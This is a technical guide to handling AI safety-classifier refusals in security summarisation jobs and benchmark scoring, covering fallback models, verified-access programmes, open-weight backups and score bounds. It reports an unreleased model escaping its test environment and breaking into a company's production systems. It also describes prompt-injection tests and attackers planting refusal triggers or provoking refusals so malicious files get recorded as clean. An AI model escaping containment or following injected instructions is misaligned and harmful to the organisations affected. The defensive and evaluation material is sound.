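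The string was also a security risk because anyone who could insert it into a document, support ticket or log could make Claude refuse to process that text. If the application kept the string in its conversation history, later requests failed too. Frichette cites malware that uses this technique, which is a problem for teams that use a model to read malware.

A saved response is a safer replacement. The team can feed its script a copy of the refusal in Anthropic's documentation and check that the ledger records "refused". It can repeat the test with a fragment of text in the response, with a null category and with a batch result marked "succeeded". These tests cover only the script. To test the live service, the team can resend a harmless report that the model refused last week. If the model now answers it, the provider may have changed its filter, which could affect comparisons between this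 week's results and last week's.

### Make refusals raise an error

Inspect's "fail_on_refusal" option raises an error when a model refuses, and the error includes the model's name and the category. By default, the first refusal ends the run. With 38 refusals scattered at random among 1,000 items, a run that takes one item at a time would stop after about 26 items on average. For a long run, the option works better with a setting that records the failed item and continues, such as "--no-fail-on-error". The team can then treat the run as incomplete until someone has dealt with each failure.

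If the team exempts graders from the option, it has to record any missing grades itself, or those refusals are silent again.

Retries can hide refusals even when the option is on. Inspect's "deepagent" retries a refused step three times by default, so an item fails only after four refusals in a row. If a model refuses a borderline request half the time and the attempts are independent, the request will succeed within four attempts 94% of the time, and the finished item will show no error. Inspect's refusal counter still runs, so the ledger should take the number of refusals from there. Inspect also has a setting that reruns items after an error, which gives refused items another chance in the same way.

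The option checks only the stop reason at the end of a generation, so it does not detect a refusal written as prose, or one where a fallback model has already answered the request. When an external tool server makes a request through Inspect, a refusal also doesn't fail the item, because it goes back to that server as an error.

### Compare refusals with fallback answers

Once a team uses a fallback model, raising an error for every refusal would produce many needless alarms. Anthropic suggests recording one event for each refusal and one for each answer from a fallback model, then alerting on the gap between the two counts. In a second run of the 1,000 items, the requested model might again decline 38 while the fallback model answers 31, leaving a gap of seven items with no answer.

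When Anthropic's server handles the fallback, a rescued response ends with an ordinary stop reason, and its refusal appears in a fallback block. The script therefore has to count refusals in both the stop reasons and the fallback blocks. If it counted only the stop reason "refusal", it would miss 31 refusals. It would find 7 refusals and 31 fallback answers, and the gap would be minus 24.

Turns that go straight to the fallback model can also distort the gap, because each adds a fallback answer without a refusal. Ten such turns in a longer conversation would raise the number of fallback answers to 41 and bring the gap to minus three. No alert would go off, although seven requests still had no answer. Matching refusals to answers by request ID avoids this.

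A sudden gap often has a cause the team can fix. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal. Calls from sub-agents or retry code may lack the fallback setting, which has to be on every request. Anthropic's server-side fallback doesn't work for batches, and a batch item that includes the setting returns an error.

The total number of refusals needs its own alert. If a new classifier declined 400 of the 1,000 items and the fallback model answered them all, the gap would be zero, but 40% of the answers would come from a model the team hadn't chosen to test.

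## Choosing what to do with a refused item

The right way to handle a refused item depends on how the answer will be used. A team that needs 200 vulnerability reports summarised by morning can use a summary from any competent model or from a person. An evaluator who wants to know what Claude Fable 5 can do can't use another model's summary, because it is evidence about the other model.

A team deciding whether to buy Fable 5 should include a fallback model in its trial if it would use one in daily work, because the team is judging how well the two models work together.

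| Remedy | To get the work done | To measure a model |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Seldom works | Biases the result unless every item gets the same number of attempts |
| Add honest context | Can help or hurt | Changes the test item |
| Use a fallback model | Usually the quickest fix | Measures the two models together |
| Apply for verified access | Worthwhile for regular security work | Measures the model at that access level |
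| Run an open-weight model | A good backup that takes preparation | Measures a different model |
| Give the item to a person | Reliable but slow | Shows whether the refusal was a mistake |
| Leave the item marked as missing | Sensible when an answer isn't worth the cost | The normal choice |

### Asking the same model again

Many scripts retry every failed request, but this seldom works after a refusal. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that in conversations, the refused content is still in the history, so the classifier reads it again with the next request.

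Retries also have drawbacks. Anthropic counts every refused request against the customer's rate limit, the number of requests it accepts in a given time. OpenAI may suspend an account that sends too many suspicious requests, and a script that resends 12 refused reports five times each sends 72 such requests instead of 12.

Clearer context sometimes helps, for instance when the original prompt contained a page of attack commands without explaining what the model should do with them, but it can also increase refusals. Among the student defenders' requests, those that claimed authorisation were refused more often. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, adding a line about a lab assignment made Claude Opus 5.5 answer fewer safe requests. A team should therefore test any new wording on a sample that includes reports the model already answers. If a new sentence gets answers for 4 of the 12 refused reports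 but causes 10 new refusals among the other 188, the team ends up with 18 refusals instead of 12.

The context has to be true, and it belongs in the standing instructions for every report. Rewording a request to get past a filter is not a remedy, because it can put the account at risk and hides the refusal from the team's own records. Anthropic charges for some kinds of refusal to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A team that thinks a block is a mistake can report it. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short description with sensitive details removed. Reporting the block won't produce a summary by morning, but it may get the filter corrected.

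One category of refusal, which Anthropic labels "reasoning_extraction", does call for a different prompt. It applies when a request asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer. A summary template with a field called "reasoning" can trigger it, whatever the report is about. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells developers to ask for something else, such as the evidence behind a result. If all 200 reports are refused, the template is a more likely cause than the reports.

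### Passing the item to a fallback model

Another model can often answer what the first one declined. With Anthropic's server-side fallback, the company's own servers make the switch within a single request:

1. The script adds a "fallbacks" setting to the request. The value is either "default" or a list of up to three models.
2. A safety classifier declines the request.
3. The server sends the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that refusal category, or to the first model on the team's list.
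4. If that model also declines, the server tries the next one on the list.
5. The script receives one response, which names the model that answered. If every model declined, it receives the last model's refusal.

Only a block by a safety classifier starts this process. If the requested model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the script gets an ordinary error. A trained refusal doesn't start it either, so an apology written by the requested model goes into the spreadsheet as before.

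A team can only name fallback models from the list of permitted targets that Anthropic publishes for each model, and the request has to be valid for every model named. If one of them lacks a feature that the request uses, the server rejects the request before any model runs. An incompatible fallback model can therefore stop all 200 summaries, including the 188 that needed no fallback.

The "default" value saves the team from maintaining a list, and it follows Anthropic's recommendations as they change. But Anthropic does not publish which model it will choose, so the substitute may change from week to week. A team that has checked one model's summaries should name that model.

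The other two methods send the second request from the customer's side. Anthropic's software kits for developers include middleware, code that sits between the script and the API and tries the listed models in order when a model refuses. The team can also write the retry itself, by checking for the stop reason "refusal" and resending the request with a different model name. This takes the most work, but it also lets the team send the item to another company's model or to one on its own machines.

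| Method | Where it works | What keeps later turns on the fallback model |
|---|---|---|
| Server-side | Claude API and the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages, but not batches or Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic's server, for about an hour |
| Client-side middleware | Any platform, with Anthropic's software kit | A shared record that the script passes along with each request |
| Manual retry | Anywhere | The team's own code |

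Bricken and colleagues warn that "retry" buttons and tool calls often build their own requests and can omit the fallback setting. When several agents work together, a refusal switches only the refused agent to the fallback model. Anthropic also advises setting a separate retry limit for each request. If six agents share three retries and four are refused, one gets no answer.

#### Partial output and later turns

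If a classifier stops the requested model partway through a streamed answer, the fallback model continues from the partial text. Without streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again from the original request. Not streaming is better for a nightly job, because nobody is watching the words appear and each summary comes from a single model.

An agent needs more care because the fragment may contain part of a tool call, such as an unfinished instruction to open a file. Anthropic tells developers to remove the first model's recorded thinking before the next turn, along with any tool calls before the switch that were meant for the developer's own software. The marker showing where the models changed must stay exactly where it was, or the server may reject the conversation.

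Later turns stay with the fallback model because the requested model would probably decline them too. This suits a team that wants the work done. Anthropic's server recognises the conversation from a hash, a short code computed from its contents, which it stores with the name of the model that answered. The server uses this record only for requests that include the fallback setting, so an evaluator who wants every turn to go to the requested model can leave the setting out and accept the refusals.

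#### What it costs

A cyber refusal before any output is free, so getting the summary from a fallback model normally costs one request at that model's price. If the refusal comes partway through, the customer also pays for the first model's input and any output it had written. The billing rules have changed since Fable 5 came out. In June 2026, Bricken and colleagues promised that all refusals before output would be free, but by September Anthropic was charging for them in three categories, including biology.

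Switching models also costs more in a long conversation. Providers keep a processed copy of the earlier text, called a prompt cache, so that the model doesn't have to reread everything on each turn. Each model needs its own cache, so a switch means building a new one. According to Bricken and colleagues, writing text to a cache costs at least 1.25 times the normal input price, while reading from it costs a tenth. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, switching would cost at least as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens, compared with 10,000 for staying with the same model.

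Anthropic refunds the difference through a fallback credit. The server-side method and the middleware claim the credit automatically. A team that writes its own retry has to claim it themselves, and the second request has to be identical to the first except for the model. The credit matters for an agent that has worked for hours, but it makes little difference for 12 separate reports.

#### Batches and busy fallback models

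Without server-side fallback, an overnight batch needs a second pass. When the results arrive, the script collects every item with the stop reason "refusal" and sends them to the fallback model, as a new batch or as direct requests. For 12 reports, direct requests are simpler. The script should attach each new summary to the original report ID and stop when the last model on the list has refused. Refused batch items don't qualify for fallback credit.

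When the fallback model is too busy and Anthropic returns the original refusal, the response also names a model to try directly. A script can read this name and try that model after a few minutes. Otherwise, it stores a blank even though the team had set up a fallback.

This is most likely to happen when refusals suddenly increase. Suppose the team's rate limit on the fallback model allows 20 requests during the job, which is enough for the usual 12 refusals. If a new classifier raises the number of refusals to 80, the fallback model answers 20 and the other 60 come back as refusals.

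### The price of a weaker model

Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do. A fallback model may be allowed to answer partly because it is less capable, and therefore less useful to an attacker. In that case, it is also less useful to the defender on the items that the first model's classifier flagged as serious.

An average over the whole job can hide this. Suppose Fable 5 makes an important mistake in 5% of its summaries and the fallback model in 20%. If Fable 5 could answer all 200 reports, about 10 summaries would contain a mistake. With the fallback model writing 12 of them, the number rises to about 12, or 5.9%, which few teams would notice. But 9 of the 12 refused reports concerned flaws that attackers were already using. Among the 30 reports on such flaws, the error rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.5%. (All of these rates are invented.)

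The easiest precaution is to have a person read the fallback model's summaries, since there are only 12. How much the fallback model's weakness matters also depends on the task. Most recent models can summarise a published report adequately, but the fallback model may be unable to do a difficult malware analysis at all.

When the task is to search for flaws, however, a second model with a lower overall score may still find some that the stronger one misses. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The small overlap is a reason to run two models on important code even when neither refuses.

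### Applying for verified access

A team that often gets refusals can apply for looser filters through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. Both programmes check who the applicant is and what the work involves.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Models with looser filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 |
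| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | The same |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | The same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities and patches | Organisations and individuals | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
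| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations | Those above, newer models including GPT-6.2 Astra, and specialised cyber models |

Approval covers only some models, as the last column shows. Anthropic's list contains no Fable model, so approval won't unblock a job on Fable 5, and the team has to move the job to another model. A team with Daybreak Blue has to choose between OpenAI's newest models with the standard filters and older ones that refuse less.

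Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days. The target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but reviews were taking longer in early December 2026 because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. A rejected organisation can apply again after seven days. The reasons for rejection that Anthropic listed in October include having a main business outside defensive security and working mostly for military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

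Approval comes with conditions that affect how a pipeline runs:

- **Login.** Until 15 December 2026, scripts with Defense Access can use API keys (passwords for programs) that expire within seven days. After that date, Anthropic no longer accepts keys for this tier, so a nightly script will need a system that issues it temporary credentials.
- **Data.** By default, Anthropic keeps data from customers in the programme so that it can look for misuse. This may rule the programme out for a team that handles other people's secrets.
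- **Customers.** Approval covers a company's own security work. A firm that summarises reports for clients needs separate approval from Anthropic for each service. OpenAI doesn't allow Daybreak in anything customers use and refers such firms to a partner programme.

After approval, somebody usually still has to switch on the looser filters. At Anthropic, an administrator of an API account has to assign the access to a workspace, a separate area within the account, other than the default one. If a company exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, including administrators, every workspace loses the access until the number comes down. At OpenAI, an API request can specify an access tier, and GPT-6.1 Terra applies the standard filters to any request that doesn't. A job can therefore start losing answers because a colleague added a user or a script omitted the tier.

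Verification reduces refusals but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic warns that approved users may still be blocked from work their tier allows, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even for Daybreak Red. The programme also changes only the cyber filters, so a report on a flaw in a laboratory's gene-sequencing machine could still trigger the biology classifier.

According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security professionals also complain that, even after verification, the same request can get a full answer one day, a cautiously shortened one another day and a refusal on a third. These complaints date from July, before Anthropic introduced its present tiers, and include no counts. Some of the variation may be ordinary randomness in the models' replies. Whatever the cause, a team with verified access still needs every check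 it had before.

Defenders clearly want these programmes. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders in August 2026, when many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. For a team that analyses malware every week, a two-day review is worth the wait, provided the team applies before it urgently needs access. A team that only summarises published reports may manage with a fallback model.

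### Running an open-weight model

An open-weight model run on a team's own machines is not subject to a provider's filter. The best-known example of a reason to keep one ready is an investigation that hosted models refused to help with.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with its usual cloud model, but that model refused.

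Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events. To analyze it, the investigators had to submit large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code to commercial models, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. TechTarget identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own infrastructure. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

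Bianco writes that the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face emphasises that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Both can be true, since starting late with a fast tool may still take less time than doing the work by hand. But running open-weight models is Hugging Face's business, and Bianco points out that most organisations could not have switched so quickly. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test such a model before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

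Secrecy is the other main attraction. The attacker's data and the credentials in it never left Hugging Face's systems. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, is quoted by InternetUA as saying that his team uses cloud models mostly for reverse engineering. It searches for vulnerabilities and writes exploits on local systems to keep the material in-house. A flaw that nobody else knows about can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and a leak would let criminals use it before a fix exists.

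Running a large model takes expensive hardware and people who can operate it. Bianco concedes that building and running a top model in-house is unrealistic for most security teams, but he argues that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. A team can test this claim on its own past cases before relying on it.

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки*, summarises Bianco's proposals for cheaper alternatives to a full in-house system. A team can rent computing power and run a model of its choice there, or several organisations in one industry can pay for a shared model. In a hybrid arrangement, the hosted model handles most requests, and the system automatically sends refused ones to a backup that the team controls.

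The hybrid is the best fit for the nightly summaries because a slow machine can handle 12 reports, but it could be too small for an incident. Hosted models refused most of what Hugging Face sent them, so a backup sized for 6% of normal traffic would have been overwhelmed. A model shared between organisations can be overwhelmed in the same way if an attack hits several of them at once, so they need to agree in advance on who gets to use it first.

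The team should test the backup on old cases with known answers, including some that the hosted model refused. The test should measure accuracy, speed and refusals, because an open-weight model can still refuse if it was trained to. GLM 5.3 refused nothing in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, but other open models may refuse some cases.

### Giving the item to a person, or leaving a gap

A person can read the refused report, decide whether the refusal was a mistake and write the summary. At ten minutes each, 12 reports take two hours. This is often less work than building a tool, and it also produces labelled examples of over-refusal that the team can use in later tests. Reviewers can't keep up when refusals jump, so the team should decide beforehand which items come first. For vulnerability reports, those are the ones about flaws that attackers are already using in software the company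 runs.

Some products let a person step in before the work stops. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, even in tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may then be asked to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. A team running overnight jobs through the API therefore has to build its own queue of items for people to review.

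It is also acceptable to leave an item unanswered, as long as everyone who uses the results can see the gap. The digest can end with a line such as "12 reports have no summary because the model refused them", followed by links to the originals so that readers who maintain the affected software can open them. In an evaluation of one model, it is normally right to record the refusal without substituting another answer.

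### Why "refused" must never mean "clean"

The most dangerous way to handle a refused item is to record it as safe by default. Suppose a company asks a model whether each of 10,000 files is malicious, and 100 of them are. The model refuses to examine 30% of the malicious files and 1% of the rest, but is always right when it answers.

| | Malicious | Clean | Total | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
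| Refused | 30 | 99 | 129 | 23% |
| Answered | 70 | 9,801 | 9,871 | 0.7% |
| All files | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

Now suppose the script marks a file as dangerous if the reply contains the verdict "malicious" and as clean otherwise. A refused file has an empty reply, so the script marks it clean. The company misses 30 of its 100 malicious files this way. Someone who later checks only the model's verdicts won't find the missed files, because all 9,871 verdicts are correct.

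Marking every refused file as malicious would be safer, but it would block 99 harmless files that people need. The script needs a third status, such as "not examined", and should hold those files until another model or a person has looked at them. Reading all 129 would take a person more than 21 hours at ten minutes each. If a fallback model can classify 110 of them and refuses the other 19, a person can read the rest in about three hours. In this example, 10 of those 19 are malicious, so files that two models have refused should go to the front of the queue.

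In this example, a refusal is useful evidence because a refused file is malicious about one time in four, compared with one in a hundred for a file picked at random. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* applies a similar idea to software flaws under the name "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". CrowdStrike argues that safeguards meant to keep a model from helping attackers can also reveal problems that defenders can interpret and act on. Such a refusal is a lead to investigate and doesn't prove that anything is wrong.

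How strongly a refusal suggests that a file is malicious depends on how much more often the model refuses malicious files than clean ones. If it refused 1% of each, the refused files would be no more dangerous than the rest. Campbell reports many refusals of malware analysis requests and none of log analysis requests, which suggests that refusals are more common with dangerous material. But that comparison is between kinds of task, and a model asked to analyse malware might refuse harmless and malicious files equally often. A team can measure both rates by running the model on a few hundred files already known to be malicious or clean. Even if the rates are equal, the refused files still haven't been examined.

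WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* warns that attackers may also try to provoke refusals. If a system stores refused files as clean, an attacker could use a refusal to get a malicious file recorded as clean.

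## Scoring an evaluation that has missing answers

An evaluator who records a refusal without substituting another answer still has to decide how the item counts. Suppose a team gives a model 200 security tasks. A safety classifier blocks 20 of them, the model solves 126 of the other 180, and a fallback model solves 10 of the 20 blocked tasks. The score is 63%, 68% or 70%, depending on what the team does with those 20. (These numbers are invented.)

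### Three scores from one run

Let *r* be the share of items that the tested model refused, including those a fallback model then helped with. Let *a* be the share of items solved among those the tested model answered itself, and *f* the share of refused items solved after the fallback model tried them. In the example, *r* is 10%, *a* is 70% and *f* is 50%.

| Score | Formula | Example | What it measures |
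|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | (1 − *r*)*a* | 63% | How much of the whole job the tested model does by itself |
| Answered-only | *a* | 70% | How good its answers are when it gives them |
| Blended | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rf* | 68% | How well the tested model and its fallback do together |

A team that will run the model without a fallback should use the strict score. If the team will use a fallback in daily work, the blended score is more useful, provided the test used the same fallback model. The answered-only score suits someone who already has an answer from the model and wants to know how much to trust it. This score is the easiest to inflate, because a model that answered only its 20 easiest tasks could reach 100%.

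An evaluator can calculate all three scores from one run with a fallback model if the harness counts the fallbacks for each item, as UK AISI's Inspect does. The blended score uses the results as they are. The strict score counts every item with a fallback as a failure, and the answered-only score leaves those items out. Items that every model refused have no fallback answer, so the evaluator has to find them by their stop reason, count them as failures in the strict and blended scores, and leave them out of the answered-only score.

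The formulas assume that one model does all the work on each item, but agents often switch models partway through. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that on most of the company's biology benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, it had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. If a fallback model finishes such a task, the result reflects both models' work, so *f* isn't the accuracy of the fallback model alone. The strict score is harsh on these tasks because it counts them as failures even if the classifier intervened at the last of 30 turns. But any rule for dividing the credit would require someone to judge how much each model had done.

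Some evaluators publish only a blended score and a refusal rate. The strict score then lies between the blended score minus the refusal rate, if the fallback solved every refused item, and the blended score, if it solved none. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a blended score of 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions in many subjects, with fallbacks on 9% of the questions. Its strict score was therefore between 44% and 53%. Claude Opus 4.8, which came second and also served as the fallback, scored just under 46%, so the range alone doesn't guarantee that Fable 5 would still rank first. If Opus solved the refused questions at its usual rate, Fable 5's strict score was about 49%, which would keep it in first place.

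### What the model would have scored

None of the three scores shows what the tested model would have achieved if nothing had stopped it. At worst, it would have solved none of the refused items, and at best all of them. Its unrestricted score therefore lies between

(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*

which is 63% to 73% in the example. The gap between the two bounds always equals the refusal rate. Adding more tasks reduces the sampling error but leaves this gap as wide as before.

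Two assumptions can narrow the range. If the tested model would have solved at least as many of the refused items as the fallback did, the lower bound rises to the blended score. This is usually plausible when the fallback is the weaker model. If the refused items were no easier for the tested model than the rest, the upper bound falls to the answered-only score. With both assumptions, the range in the example shrinks to 68–70%. The second assumption is riskier, because a classifier may block security tasks that the model is very good at.

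A developer can measure the unrestricted score by running the same model without the filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 with identical weights but different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a table footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which an earlier version of its cyber safeguards intervened. But the benchmark's 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and GPU performance, and paddo notes that none of these is cybersecurity.

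The blog post's argument that the gap is real, based on a standard error of only about two points for each score, is weak. If the two runs were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic's footnote is better evidence because the company can see which tasks its safeguards interrupted.

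### Why refused items differ from the rest

Deleting the refused items is harmless only if they resemble the others. Statisticians classify missing data with terms that go back to Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data*:

- Data are **missing completely at random** when the gaps have nothing to do with the items, as when a server fault loses one reply in 20.
- Data are **missing at random** when the chance of a gap depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic. Within a topic, the missing items are like the rest.
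- Data are **missing not at random** when the chance of a gap still depends on the missing result after the evaluator has accounted for everything on record. This happens if a filter tends to block the hardest malware tasks and nobody has recorded how hard each task is.

The name "missing at random" is misleading because such gaps can follow a strong pattern. For example, an invented test has 100 tasks, 60 on log analysis and 40 on malware. Without a filter, the model would solve 48 of the log tasks and 20 of the malware tasks, and score 68%. The filter blocks 30 of the malware tasks and none of the log tasks.

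| | Refused malware tasks are typical | Refused malware tasks are harder |
|---|---|---|
| Malware tasks solved among the 10 answered | 5 | 8 |
| Answered-only score | 75.7% | 80.0% |
| Score after reweighting by topic | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| Bounds | 53% to 83% | 56% to 86% |
| Score with no filter | 68% | 68% |

The answered-only score is too high in both columns. Malware makes up 40% of the original test but only 14% of the items left after deletion, so the score reflects a different mix of topics. In the first column, the evaluator can correct this by calculating the solve rate for each topic and weighting it by that topic's share of the original test. In the second column, this reweighting doesn't change the score, because the ten malware tasks the model answered were the easy ones. The evaluator cannot tell from the answered items which column applies, and only the bounds are correct in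 both.

Refusals cluster by type of task. Anthropic re-released Fable 5 in July 2026 with a stricter filter, and *Fable 5 is back* compares its results on Mercor's software engineering test with those from the original release. The score fell from 61.3% to 59.3% on software integration tasks, and from 69.7% to 50.3% on observability tasks, which involve finding faults from the data that running systems produce. An evaluator who had recorded the type of each task could at least see which types lost the most.

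There is less evidence on difficulty. Harder tasks tend to take more steps, and each step gives the classifier another chance to intervene. Timeouts are different from refusals, but they can also end a long run early. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) stopped every run of its benchmark after five hours, which cut off 3.1% of runs on the easiest group of tasks and 6.4% on the hardest.

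A classifier can also remove the items that matter most to the result. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers tried to hijack Fable 5.1 with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads. The safeguards passed 64% of requests to a fallback model, and every successful attack was on the fallback. Fable 5.1 gave 2,826 answers itself, and paddo notes that none of these attacks worked. Scoring only these answers gives Fable 5.1 a perfect record on a sample that excludes the requests the classifier rated most suspicious. Fable 5.1 may well be very robust, but this score can't show how it would have handled those requests.

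### Worked results for Claude Fable 5.1

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives blended and strict scores from a run that used two weaker models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as fallbacks. The published percentages are precise enough to work out how many tasks each one represents, and rows marked "derived" come from this calculation.

| | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 262 | 267 |
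| Fallback-assisted tasks | 195 (74.4%) | 23 (8.6%) |
| Blended score | 22.90% | 85.02% |
| Strict score | 10.69% | 79.03% |
| Tasks solved, with fallback answers (derived) | 60 | 227 |
| Tasks solved by Fable 5.1 alone (derived) | 28 | 211 |
| Answered-only score (derived) | 28 of 67, or 41.8% | 211 of 244, or 86.5% |
| Solved among fallback-assisted tasks (derived) | 32 of 195, or 16.4% | 16 of 23, or 69.6% |
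| Bounds with nothing refused (derived) | 10.7% to 85.1% | 79.0% to 87.6% |

On Terminal-Bench, the choice of score makes a moderate difference. Without refusals, Fable 5.1 would have scored between 79% and 88%, and the two narrowing assumptions reduce that range to 85.0% to 86.5%. Sampling error is now the larger problem, because the 267 attempts are probably three at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

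The three scores differ widely on SRE Bench. A fallback model helped with 32 of the 60 solved tasks, so the blended score of 22.9% largely measures Opus. The answered-only score is almost twice as high, but it is based on only 67 tasks, and its 95% Wilson interval runs from 31% to 54%. The lower and upper bounds are 74 percentage points apart, and even with both narrowing assumptions, the unrestricted score could be anywhere from 22.9% to 41.8%.

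SRE usually stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It includes the kind of fault-finding on which Mercor saw Fable 5's score drop, so the heavy refusals here fit the same pattern. They also make this benchmark unsuitable for judging what the unfiltered model can do.

The solve rate was 16.4% on the 195 fallback-assisted tasks and 41.8% on the other 67. Either the fallback models are weaker or the fallback-assisted tasks are harder. The evaluator could find out by running Opus 5 alone on all 262 tasks. If it solved about 16% of the fallback-assisted tasks and 40% of the others, the fallback-assisted tasks would be harder, and Fable 5.1 would probably have done worse on them too. If it solved about 16% of both groups, the difference would more likely come from the models.

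An average over many benchmarks can hide a large effect on one of them. Counting fallback-assisted tasks as failures lowered Fable 5.1's result on the Vals Index, the company's overall measure, by about one point, from 67.87% to 66.85%, but more than halved its score on SRE Bench.

### From second place to 94th

The largest published effect is for the older Fable 5 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Biology and chemistry filters presumably did most of the blocking, but the arithmetic is the same for security. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback answers, which put it second on Vals AI's list. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score fell to 55.56% and the rank to 94th. Newer models have since moved the 93.18% score down to tenth place on the list.

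The article gives no refusal rate for this test, but the two scores put it between 37.6% and 44.4%. Fable 5 must have refused at least the 37.6% of questions that the fallback model solved, and it can't have refused any of the 55.6% that it answered correctly itself. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% of the questions it answered, but a reader who saw only its 94th place might conclude that it is poor at science.

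Second place is also misleading because someone who sent the same questions through the API with no fallback would have received no answer to at least three in eight of them.

### Percentages that don't fit together

A reader can use the refusal rate to check published scores against one another. *Agents' Last Exam* tests agents on long professional tasks, such as reconstructing a 3D model or parsing company accounts. Sun and colleagues report that Fable 5 fully solved 22.0% of the tasks, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Each model ran in its developer's coding tool.

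*Claude's Benchmark Problems* divides Fable 5's result in two. It gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for those where its safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. It also states that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. If *d* is the share of diverted tasks, the overall rate should be

22.8(1 − *d*) + 17.6*d* = 22.0

which gives a *d* of 0.8/5.2, or about 15%. Rounding in the published figures could move this to anywhere between 13% and 17%, but not to 35%. With 35% of tasks diverted, the overall rate would have been 21.0%. The 35% may count something else, such as every task with at least one flagged request, or it may come from a different set of runs. It can't describe the same tasks as the three pass rates.

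The discrepancy affects the ranking. If 15% of the tasks were diverted, Fable 5's strict score is about 19.3%, well ahead of Opus 4.8. If the true share is 35%, its strict score is 14.8%, and it falls slightly behind.

The diverted tasks were probably not much harder in general. The article compares the 22.8% with a rate of 23.8% for GPT-5.5, apparently on the same undiverted tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done about as well on the diverted ones. Fable 5's lower rate on the diverted tasks would then come mostly from the switch to Opus 4.8. This fits Fable 5's original system card, where Anthropic states that the model scores much like Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers trigger. But 15% of the 152 public tasks is only about 23, and one more success among them would have raised the 17.6% by about four points.

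These figures date from June 2026. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, now lists version 1.1 with 122 tasks, and results on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

### Comparing two models

Two models usually refuse different items, so their answered-only scores cover different sets of items. A fairer comparison uses only the items that both models answered. In the invented example below, two models attempt the same 200 tasks, and both refuse 5 of them.

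| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 10 |
| Answered-only score | 96 of 160, or 60.0% | 101 of 190, or 53.2% |
| Score on the 155 tasks both answered | 93, or 60.0% | 87, or 56.1% |
| Strict score | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| Bounds with nothing refused | 48.0% to 68.0% | 50.5% to 55.5% |

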